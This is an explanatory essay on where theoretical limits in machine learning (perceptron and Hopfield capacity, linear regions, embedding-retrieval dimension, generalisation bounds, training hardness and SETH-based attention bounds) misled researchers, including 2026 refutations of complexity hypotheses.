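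With that reservation, the measurements suggest that some pairs of features overlap far more than random directions would. Typical-case estimates that assume random directions leave these pairs out. Suppose 100 features are active in the million-feature layer, and ten of them overlap by 0.3 with a feature that is absent. Those ten raise the absent feature's readout by 3, while the other 90, if their directions are random, typically shift it by only 0.15. How often such overlaps cause errors depends on how often the feature is present when the ten are active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that autoencoder features that are active together tend to overlap constructively.

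## Where bounds on storage and expressive power misled

Researchers calculated limits on what neural networks can store and express decades before anyone counted features in language models. Later work shows how well five of those limits predicted what networks do. The theorems hold, but the mistakes came from applying them to networks, inputs or standards of success that they don't cover.

### The perceptron

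A perceptron is a single neuron that classifies an input as +1 or −1 according to the sign of the input's inner product with the neuron's N weights. P inputs have 2ᴾ possible labellings, and the perceptron's storage capacity depends on how many of them it can reproduce.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points for which a model can reproduce every labelling. Under the definition in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), the model only has to do this for at least one dataset of that size. A perceptron with N weights has a VC dimension of exactly N, but this does not mean that a perceptron with 1,000 weights can store labels for any 1,000 points, or that it will always fail on more.

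In fact it can usually store almost twice as many. Thomas Cover proved this in 1965 by adding one point at a time, an argument that *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces. Take a labelling that the perceptron can already reproduce, and add a new point. If the boundary between the classes can pass exactly through that point without changing the other labels, a slight tilt gives the point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one weight, so the number C of reproducible labellings follows the rule

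C(N, P + 1) = C(N, P) + C(N − 1, P)

The fraction of labellings of P points that a perceptron with N weights can reproduce equals the probability that P − 1 coin flips give fewer than N heads, provided that no N or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can reproduce every labelling of 1,000 points and all but two of the 2¹⁰⁰¹ labellings of 1,001 points. The fraction is 99% at 1,900 points, exactly half at 2,000 (2N) and 1.5% at 2,100. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also interprets 2N as the average number of randomly labelled points a perceptron will have stored if one keeps adding them until it fails.

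The VC dimension is N because a single impossible labelling counts as failure. *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the Ising-perceptron* therefore describes it as an extremal concept, in contrast to typical or average quantities. When N is 1,000, it is a mistake to conclude that 1,001 labels are too many to store just because some labelling of 1,001 points is impossible.

The lower figure still applies when the labels are unfavourable. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that capacity falls below 2N if similar inputs need different labels, but never below N under the same condition on the points. A review, *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), describes correlations as raising capacity. Correlation can have either effect, raising capacity when similar inputs need the same label and lowering it when they need different ones.

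A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels on 4,096 activation vectors in general position, and it can usually fit random labels on up to about 8,000. High accuracy on the probe's training examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the feature being probed. The VC dimension is better known for its use in predicting accuracy on new examples, which is a separate problem.

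### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a memory made of N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1. The usual way to store M patterns is the Hebbian rule, which sets the weight between two neurons by multiplying their values in each pattern, adding up the products and dividing by N. To recall a pattern, the network starts near it, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input.

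Suppose the network is already in a stored pattern. Each neuron then receives its correct value with strength 1, plus crosstalk from the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √(M/N). This is the formula for interference between features, with stored patterns in place of active features and neurons in place of dimensions. Here too, the capacity depends on how many readouts must be right at once:

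| What must be correct | Capacity | Patterns for N = 1,000 | Wrong bits per pattern after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of every pattern | N/(4 ln N) | 36 | 0.00005 |
| Every bit of most patterns | N/(2 ln N) | 72 | 0.09 |
| Nearly all bits | 0.138N | 138 | 3.5 |

The last column follows from treating the crosstalk as normally distributed. According to *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (2024), John Hopfield derived the middle formula from a similar noise argument and had already noticed that capacity grows in proportion to N if a small fraction of errors is acceptable. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) traces 0.138N to Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, who used methods from the physics of magnetic materials. It traces the strictest formula to McEliece and colleagues. If a fraction δ of the starting bits is wrong, the capacity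 given by the strictest formula is multiplied by (1 − 2δ)², so starting with 10% of the bits wrong lowers the capacity from 36 patterns to 23.

"A Hopfield network stores 0.138N patterns" is misleading without a standard for successful recall. In a network of 1,000 neurons storing 138 patterns, a typical pattern has three or four wrong bits after one update, and these can cause further errors. Reaching the strict limit of 37 patterns for exact recall does not make the memory useless. That limit is accurate for exact recall, and *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) describes it as a sharp threshold. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) reports strong numerical evidence that exact recall fails if the number of patterns grows faster than N/ln N.

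Treating any of these figures as a limit on the network itself is a bigger mistake, because they all assume the Hebbian rule. Each neuron is a perceptron that has to output the right value for every stored pattern, so Cover's count applies. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (Hillar, 2014) gives a ceiling of 2N random patterns for any learning rule. For 1,000 neurons, that is 2,000 patterns, compared with 36 or 138 under the Hebbian rule.

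Even this ceiling applies only to random patterns in which about half the neurons are active. Hillar designed sparsely connected networks that store special families of patterns and recover them from noisy versions. The number of patterns stored grows faster than any power of N. Earlier networks with exponential storage tolerated almost no noise.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) went further by using real-valued patterns and a different update rule. It proves that the number of random patterns such a network can store can grow exponentially with their dimension d, as √p · c^((d−1)/4), where p is the acceptable probability of failure and c depends on the settings. But the network keeps a separate copy of each pattern, so its storage must grow with the number of patterns, as it did in the transformers that Basareh and colleagues trained on random facts.

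### Linear regions

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, the network computes a linear function. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into regions, with one linear function in each, and more regions allow more complicated functions.

Depth can greatly increase the number of linear regions in a ReLU network. Two ReLU neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 so that each half covers the whole interval, and a second pair in the next layer can fold the result again. Twenty such layers contain 40 neurons and produce 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, whereas one layer of 40 neurons with a single input produces at most 41. In 2014, Guido Montúfar and colleagues used this kind of folding to show that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

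This result suggested that deep networks succeed because they can represent functions far too complicated for shallow ones. That explanation requires trained networks to have close to the maximum number of regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that they have far fewer.

They proved that if the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

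(T · number of neurons)ⁿ/n!

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. For 40 neurons and one input, the bound is 40T instead of a million.

Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images, averaging over five planes in each of ten runs. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons, or roughly 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons. During training it fell slightly, then recovered, and it never grew exponentially.

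The same three layers could produce at least 2.1 million regions in a plane. The first two can each fold the plane ten times in both directions, making 10,000 copies, and the third can cut each copy into 211 pieces. With five layers of 20 neurons, the possible number of regions rises to 21 billion, while half the square of the number of neurons is only 5,000.

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on random data, which the networks could only memorise and for which more regions would have been useful. The number of regions still stayed close to its starting value. A folded function requires later neurons to switch on and off many times as the input moves along a line. This takes either very steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together precisely. Neither is likely to arise at random, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning them. The theorem does not guarantee low counts after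 training, because T could grow, so the evidence for trained networks comes from these experiments.

The mistake was to assume that training achieves the expressive power that the best possible weights would give. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) calls the gap between the two the "high-capacity low-reality phenomenon". The exponential maximum is still correct, and it is the right quantity for proofs that must cover every setting of the weights. It also shows that some highly repetitive functions need far fewer neurons in a deep network than in a shallow one. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer is a similar guarantee, since it shows that such directions can exist but not that training finds them.

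### Memorising training examples

A linear regression with P coefficients can fit any P examples in general position. Many researchers have assumed that a neural network can also memorise about as many examples as it has parameters. The VC dimension suggests an even higher number for deep ReLU networks, because it grows with their depth as well as their number of weights. Both figures assume the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them.

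In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples a network can be trained to fit. They trained a network on a small sample until it classified every example correctly, then started again with a larger sample, and continued until repeated attempts failed. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to avoid mistaking unfinished training for a lack of capacity. Their main dataset contained 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

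With random labels, networks fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. With the correct labels, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, fit more examples than they had parameters, but fully connected networks did not. Parameter counts therefore overestimated capacity for random labels and underestimated it for convolutional networks with correct labels.

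The two errors have different causes. For random labels, there may be good weights that training does not find. Storing one label per parameter, as the rule of thumb assumes, would also take nearly all of the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured on random text, because a random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits. Correct labels follow patterns, so a network that has learned what a class looks like does not need to memorise each image separately.

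Increasing the number of classes made correct labels harder to fit but random labels easier. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, fit more correctly labelled images than training on the full dataset at each step, but not more randomly labelled ones. The number of examples a network could fit therefore depended on the data and the optimiser as well as on the network.

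Parameter counts predicted how capacity grew, since the number of memorised examples rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Adding depth increased capacity more per parameter than adding width did, even for random labels, so depth had a real advantage even though trained networks have few linear regions. But much of the parameters' numerical precision went unused. A network with 8-bit parameters could fit one random label for every four parameters, or 32 bits of memory.

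### Searching with embeddings

Many search systems represent each document and query by a single embedding vector and return the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query vector. The document vectors correspond to feature directions and the query vector to a probe, except that each query can have a vector suited to its own set of documents.

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller, Boratko and colleagues asked how many dimensions a retrieval system's embeddings need if users may want any k of n documents. Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing +1 if the document is relevant and −1 if not. The table's sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have those signs. Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed is either the sign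 rank or one less. They concluded that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of documents that no query can return.

The theorem is correct, but the sign rank is very small. Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved in 1985 that it is at most 2k + 1 if no query has more than k relevant documents, however many documents there are. For pairs of documents, four dimensions are enough. Give each document its own angle t and the vector

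(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2

which has length 1. To retrieve the documents at angles a and b, choose the query whose score is, apart from a constant,

−(1 − cos(t − a)) · (1 − cos(t − b))

Multiplying this out gives only a constant and multiples of the four coordinates, so such a query vector exists. Its score is higher at a and b than at any other angle, whether there are 46 documents or a billion.

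The differences in score can be extremely small, though. For 46 evenly spaced documents, the smallest is about 0.00003. For 50,000 documents it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The revised paper by Weller and colleagues moves the sign-rank proof to an appendix, acknowledges that the sign rank depends only on k, and instead requires relevant documents to outscore the others by at least 2γ. If this must hold for every set of k documents, then

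d ≥ ln(n choose k)/ln(1 + 1/γ)

For pairs and γ = 0.1, this lower bound is only 12 dimensions for a million documents and 17 for a billion. For any 100 of a million documents, it rises to 425, but no number of dimensions would be enough at that γ. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, derive a ceiling of about 1/√k on the difference in score. For k = 100 the ceiling is about 0.1, while γ = 0.1 requires a difference of 0.2.

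Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the best achievable margin takes on the order of k · ln(n/k) dimensions. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, and their proof uses methods from that field. The number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with n, the size of the collection, which helps to explain how a system with 768 dimensions can search 20 million passages.

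#### A best case that was not the best

Weller and colleagues also optimised document and query vectors directly, without a language model, to find the best performance that any model could reach. When every pair of documents had to be the correct result for some query, the optimisation failed at 10 documents in four dimensions, 47 in 12 and 626 in 45. They fitted a cubic curve to such results and extended it to estimate a limit of 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions. They concluded that even the largest embeddings could not represent every pair in a web-scale search.

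Four dimensions suffice for any number of documents, so this curve reflects the optimisation method rather than the geometry. Bangachev and colleagues confirmed this by changing the training objective. With InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, the number of dimensions needed rose in the same way. With a sigmoid loss, it stayed close to five almost regardless of the number of documents.

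#### The LIMIT test

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from short descriptions of fictional people and the things they like. Each query is a question about who likes a particular thing, and two people are correct answers. The 1,000 queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people. The small version of the dataset contains only these 46 people, while the full version has 50,000.

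Recall is the share of correct people the system finds. The table reports recall for the top two results in the small version and the top 100 in the full one. GTE-ModernColBERT uses several vectors per document and BM25 matches words, so neither of these last two systems uses a single embedding.

| System | Dimensions | Recall, 46 people, top 2 | Recall, 50,000 people, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
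| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | – | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | – | 97.8% | 93.6% |

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats these failures as evidence for the theoretical bound. A VentureBeat article for developers quoted advice that repeatedly finding only one of several relevant documents is "a clear indication that you are hitting the geometric limitations".

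But LIMIT easily fits into these embeddings. A model with 4,096 dimensions could give the 46 people perpendicular directions and put everyone else in the remaining 4,050 dimensions. A query halfway between two of those directions would then score 0.71 for those two people and 0 for everyone else.

The fine-tuning experiments of Weller and colleagues support this. A model trained on the test queries reached a recall of 85.5% in the top two with 32 dimensions, while one trained on similar queries about other things reached only 2.8% in the top ten, even with 1,024 dimensions. The models could represent the answers but did not learn a general way to find them. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the small version fits into 12 dimensions and that the failures suggest other weaknesses, but they still describe single-vector models as fundamentally limited by their dimension.

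They also point out that scores rose with the number of dimensions. On the small version, Promptriever's recall in the top two rose from 6% with 32 dimensions to 54% with 4,096. However, they produced the shorter embeddings by truncating the full ones, which can discard information that a model trained for 32 dimensions could have fitted in. Dimension does not explain BM25's success well either. When they replaced the things people like with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, so it had relied mainly on matching words.

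#### Measuring the geometric limit directly

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the 2k + 1 result in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* to argue that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) then tested whether existing document embeddings allow query vectors that rank the relevant documents first. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for such a vector for each query. The resulting recall is a lower bound on the best recall possible with those document vectors.

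They did this for 20 datasets and two models, with 768 and 2,560 dimensions. On nearly all the datasets, suitable query vectors gave a recall of at least 95%. With the models' own query vectors, recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%. Fine-tuning the larger model on LIMIT gave perfect recall on the training queries but only 6.8% on new ones, even though every relevant person had appeared in training. A fine-tuned model with several vectors per document reached 99.8% on new queries.

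Typical-case estimates can also mislead if the cases of interest are not typical, and Cover's typical capacity would have been a poor guide here. Each query vector acts as a perceptron that separates relevant documents from the rest. For 768 dimensions, Cover's capacity of 2N is only 1,536 points, far below the 50,000 documents in LIMIT. But that capacity assumes random labels, which put about half the points in each class, while a LIMIT query has only two relevant documents, which makes the separation much easier.

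The high ceiling does not prove that a practical model could find these query vectors without access to the answers. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task for which a small network can produce perfect query vectors, but any learner that uses only aggregate statistics of the training data needs exponentially many of those statistics to do noticeably better than chance. A learner that can use individual examples solves the task quickly. The researchers note that the task is contrived and that better fine-tuning might narrow the gap they measured on real datasets.

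#### Where dimension does matter

The one clear exception among the 20 datasets was a collection in which the median query has 529 relevant documents. The theory predicts this, because the number of dimensions needed grows with k. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed collections for which single vectors need exponential size but several vectors per document need only polynomial size. Because 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough, exponentially many dimensions can be needed only if some queries have exponentially many relevant documents. Fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models on the paper's benchmark.

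Dimension may also matter in ordinary searches. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions. In its tests with shortened embeddings, easy queries needed only 32 dimensions, while hard ones needed 256. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives a law relating performance to the number of dimensions and model size. Neither kind of result distinguishes between having too few dimensions and failing to learn. The method of Wikum and colleagues could help distinguish them for the failed product searches, because if a vector exists that ranks the right products first, the embedding had enough dimensions for that search.

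## Where bounds on generalisation and training misled

A network that fits its training examples may still fail on new ones. The generalisation gap is the network's error on new examples (test error) minus its training error, and learning theorists have proved many bounds on it. Other theorems limit how quickly anyone can train a network or run a trained one.

### Counting every function a network could compute

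The oldest approach covers all the functions a network can compute, regardless of which one training selects. A uniform-convergence bound promises that, for most random draws of training examples, every function in a set has a training error close to its test error. In a standard version for n examples and two classes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no gap exceeds

√((8/n) · ln(4S/δ))

Here S is the largest number of ways the functions can label 2n points. If the VC dimension D is below 2n, S is at most (2en/D)^D. If D is 2n or more, S is 2²ⁿ.

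With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound on the gap between training and test error is 13 percentage points for a VC dimension of 10, 36 points for 100 and 95 points for 1,000. A deep ReLU network with a million parameters has a VC dimension of roughly a million or more, which gives a bound of 333 points. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing, because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a VC dimension of one million, about 8.6 billion examples are needed to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

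Better constants would not solve the problem. Suppose the inputs come from a set of 100,000 points, and the network can reproduce every labelling of them. Then some setting of the weights is right on the 50,000 training examples and wrong on all the other points. A guarantee that must also hold for this setting is too weak to be useful for the setting that training finds.

### Networks that fit random labels

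In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether training reaches only a small set of simple functions, in which case the VC dimension of the whole network would be irrelevant. They replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. Once the networks began to improve, they quickly fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test error approached 90%, the same as guessing, as the share of random labels approached 100%.

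*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result was so damaging. No network can predict random labels for new images, so the test error must be high. If training could reach only simple functions, the gap between training and test error would be small, and the training error would be high too. But the training error was almost zero, so training can reach more than simple functions. Yet the same networks do well on new images after training on the true labels. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks could generalise well without it.

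### A guarantee for typical training runs only

A narrower bound might cover only the functions that training produces from typical samples of correctly labelled data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that even this can fail. A simplified version of their linear example, with numbers chosen for illustration, has 1,000 training examples:

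- Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0158 times the label (+1 or −1). It also has a million noise coordinates, each randomly +0.001 or −0.001, so the noise vector has length 1.
- Training takes a single step, which sets the weights to the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.
- On a new input, the signal moves the readout by 0.25 in the correct direction. The noise overlaps slightly with the 1,000 noise vectors in the weights and typically moves the readout by 0.03, which is the interference formula √(k/d) again. The classifier is therefore almost never wrong.
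- Now reverse the noise in every training input, but keep the signals and labels. Each reversed noise vector has an overlap of −1 with its original, so the readout is about 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 in the correct direction. The classifier gets all 1,000 of these inputs wrong.

The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. So for a typical sample, a classifier trained on the reversed version has almost no test error but gets every example in the original sample wrong. Any set that contains the classifiers training typically produces must include such classifiers, so a bound for the whole set must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between training and test error. Nagarajan and Kolter also give an example with a neural network.

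The classifier in this example does worse on the sample than on new inputs, so the gap is in the harmless direction. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error, would be tiny, but only because every classifier in the set is already known to have a low test error. The bound was supposed to establish that. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

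These examples do not contradict the classical theory. A classification or regression problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence need not explain how one algorithm generalises on one distribution. Learnability in this sense requires success on every distribution, not just the one a given network is trained on.

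### Bounds that favour short descriptions

A useful guarantee need not treat all functions alike. Compression bounds give a stronger guarantee for a classifier that has a short description. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the probability that test error exceeds training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Now allow each classifier a failure probability of δ/2ᶜ, where C is the length of its description in bits. If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for t gives

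test error ≤ training error + √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution Q. They replace C · ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a distribution P chosen before seeing the data, and they add a small logarithmic term. The divergence measures how far training has moved Q from P.

A compression bound on the generalisation gap depends on how many bits it takes to describe the network, rather than on how many parameters the network has. With 50,000 training examples, a network with a million 16-bit parameters, stored uncompressed, has a bound of more than 1,000 percentage points, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100. If the same network can be compressed to 8,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound falls to 24 points.

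This formula also handles random labels correctly. Even with no training error, it gives a useful guarantee only if the network's description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example. Random labels in ten classes carry 3.3 bits each, so almost any network that fits them needs a description longer than that. A network that fits the true labels can have a much shorter description.

A compression bound also works in the example with a million noise coordinates. Keeping only the signal weight leaves a classifier that takes about 21 bits to describe, 20 for the weight's position and one for its sign. With 1,000 examples, its test error is at most 9%, but this guarantee covers only the compressed classifier, not the one that training produced.

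The same limitation affected the first such results for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters. They trained the models in a form with very few adjustable numbers, and mixed the predictions with a uniform guess to keep the loss finite. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds, the opposite of what parameter counting suggests. But Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) acknowledge in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models wrote poor text.

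The later work counts each token, rather than each document, as an example. The simple formula gives a rough idea of how much this can help with language models. At 2.9 bits per example, ten million documents allow a description of at most 29 million bits, but a billion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 billion. If each document has 1,000 tokens, counting tokens raises the limit to 29 billion bits, and the model fits without compression. With milder compression, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text.

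Tokens in a document are not independent, so the later proof uses martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. The resulting bound compares the model's loss on the tokens that occurred with its expected loss on the tokens that could have followed the same contexts. This is weaker than a guarantee of good performance on entirely new documents.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the 2023 bounds, argues more broadly that a model can be extremely flexible and still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. A polynomial with more coefficients than data points behaves this way if training penalises high powers more heavily. It can fit noise, but training produces a smooth curve when one fits the data. On this view, PAC-Bayes and similar frameworks had long accounted for behaviour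 that seemed peculiar to neural networks.

Wilson's reply is convincing about the VC bound, which was unsuitable for networks this large. But it leaves part of the original question open, because a compression bound takes the network's short description as given and does not explain why gradient descent finds networks that compress so well. Nobody can calculate the compression bound before training, either.

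### Training a three-node network

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. If a fast method could solve every case of an NP-complete problem, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

The network has two hidden neurons, each with a threshold, and an output neuron that fires only if both of them do. Each hidden neuron draws a flat boundary through the input space, and the positive examples must lie on the correct side of both. With one boundary, this is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. With two, the training data can encode a hard puzzle: given some objects and some groups of them, split the objects into two sets so that neither set contains a whole group. The network has one input per object, and the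 examples are as follows:

- The input with only zeros is a positive example.
- For each object, the input with a single 1 in that object's position is a negative example.
- For each group, the input with a 1 for every member is a positive example.

To reject the negative examples, the network must place each object beyond one of the two boundaries, which sorts the objects into two sets. If all the members of a group were beyond the same boundary, the group's input would be too, and the network would wrongly reject it. So weights that fit the data exist only if the puzzle has a solution, and any solution gives such weights.

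Gradient descent nevertheless trains networks with billions of parameters. The theorem concerns the hardest possible data for a network with exactly two hidden neurons. Ordinary data are unlikely to encode such a puzzle, and extra neurons can make even the hardest data easy to fit. With one hidden neuron per object, each neuron can stay off for its own object's negative example and fire for every other input. If every group has at least two members, this network fits all the examples without any search. It doesn't solve the puzzle, because it no longer has to sort the objects into two sets.

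The random-label experiments suggest that whether training can fit a dataset depends more on the network's size than on patterns in the data. Zhang and colleagues used networks with far more parameters than images and fitted random labels, which contain no pattern that could guide training, without changing the settings. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that, as the number of examples grew, training stopped fitting random labels well before that number reached the number of parameters.

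Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns the difficulty of finding a perfect fit or proving that none exists, whereas training usually only has to reach a low error. Computational hardness still matters when the data encode a hard problem, as in the contrived retrieval task that Wikum and colleagues constructed.

### Attention and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some bounds on running time assume more than P ≠ NP, including one for attention, the step in which each token in a transformer gathers information from the others. Every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value. The output for a token is an average of all the values, weighted in proportion to exp(⟨query, key⟩). Computing this directly for N tokens takes N² inner products, or 10 billion for 100,000 tokens.

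Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that no method can compute attention in far fewer than N² steps on every input of N tokens, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Alman and Song (2023) found a method that approximates attention in nearly linear time when the vectors' entries are below a certain size, and showed that above that size any accurate method needs nearly N² steps if SETH holds.

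The proofs connect attention to a problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, is there a pair, one from each list, whose inner product is 0? A simplified reduction shows the connection:

- For each vector a in the first list, use −4·ln(N)·a as a query. Use the vectors in the second list as keys with value 0.
- Add one more key with value 1, and an extra coordinate that makes its inner product with every query −2·ln(N).
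- A key orthogonal to a has weight 1 before normalisation, the added key has weight 1/N², and every other key has weight at most 1/N⁴.

If the vector a has an orthogonal partner, the output for a is at most 1/N². Otherwise, the output is at least N/(N + 1). Even a rough approximation of attention can distinguish these two cases, so a fast method for approximating attention would also solve Orthogonal Vectors quickly.

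The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a conjecture about k-SAT. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an OR of at most k variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps for some constant c above 0. SETH states that for every ε above 0, there is a k for which no method solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps.

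The reduction turns a formula into vectors by splitting its v variables into two halves and listing all 2^(v/2) assignments for each half. Each half-assignment gets a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Since N is 2^(v/2), solving Orthogonal Vectors in N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which would contradict SETH.

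### What the refutation changed

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted both hypotheses. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in a time of about

2^(O(v · log log v/√(log v)))

The exponent eventually falls below cv for every positive c, so ETH is false, and so is SETH, which implies ETH. An internal Claude model independently found a method for 3-SAT, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a Lean proof.

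Because SETH is false, it no longer gives a reason to believe that attention needs nearly N² steps, though attention may still need that many. The reduction from Orthogonal Vectors is still valid. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new SAT algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors and that the conjecture about its difficulty remains open.

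| Statement | Main support before October 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps for some c > 0 (ETH) | Decades without a faster method | False |
| Orthogonal Vectors needs nearly N² steps | SETH | Open, without that support |
| Attention needs nearly N² steps on some inputs | SETH, through Orthogonal Vectors | Open, but true if the row above is true |
| No fast method trains every three-node network | P ≠ NP | Unchanged, because P versus NP is open |

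Other possible supports for the attention bound are weaker or no longer available. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many results based on ETH still hold under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. That hypothesis excludes only running times such as 2^(v^0.99). It can't replace SETH here because it allows the 2^(0.95v) steps that a faster method for Orthogonal Vectors would give.

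A better candidate is a version of SETH with no limit on clause length, which Brunner and colleagues describe as still open. The construction with half-assignments also works for long clauses, so this version would rule out any method for Orthogonal Vectors or attention that takes N^1.9 steps times a fixed power of the vectors' dimension. But the known technique for reducing the number of clauses doesn't apply to long ones, so the vectors may need many more coordinates than under SETH.

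The Hyperclique Hypothesis, which concerns a search problem in generalised graphs, was another basis for believing that Orthogonal Vectors is difficult. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in November with an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI.

Chukhin proved, without relying on any hypothesis, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need nearly N² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors if the dimension is at least a suitable power of log N. This does not restore the bound for attention, because attention adds up a long list of numbers for every token, which such circuits cannot do efficiently.

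Recent results are a reason for caution about the open conjecture. In the same October, Alman and Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two more standard hypotheses. The first was that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes nearly n² steps, and the new method takes n^1.9992. The second was that finding all shortest paths in a network takes nearly n³ steps, and the new method takes n^2.9995.

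Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contrasts these hypotheses with P ≠ NP. A fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so it seems implausible. The other hypotheses had no comparable theorem behind them and rested mostly on the fact that many people had tried and failed to find something faster. Fischer therefore treats such hypotheses as descriptions of the current limits of known algorithms rather than as dogma. On that reading, the quadratic bound for attention reflects the fact that nobody knows a much faster method that works for every input.

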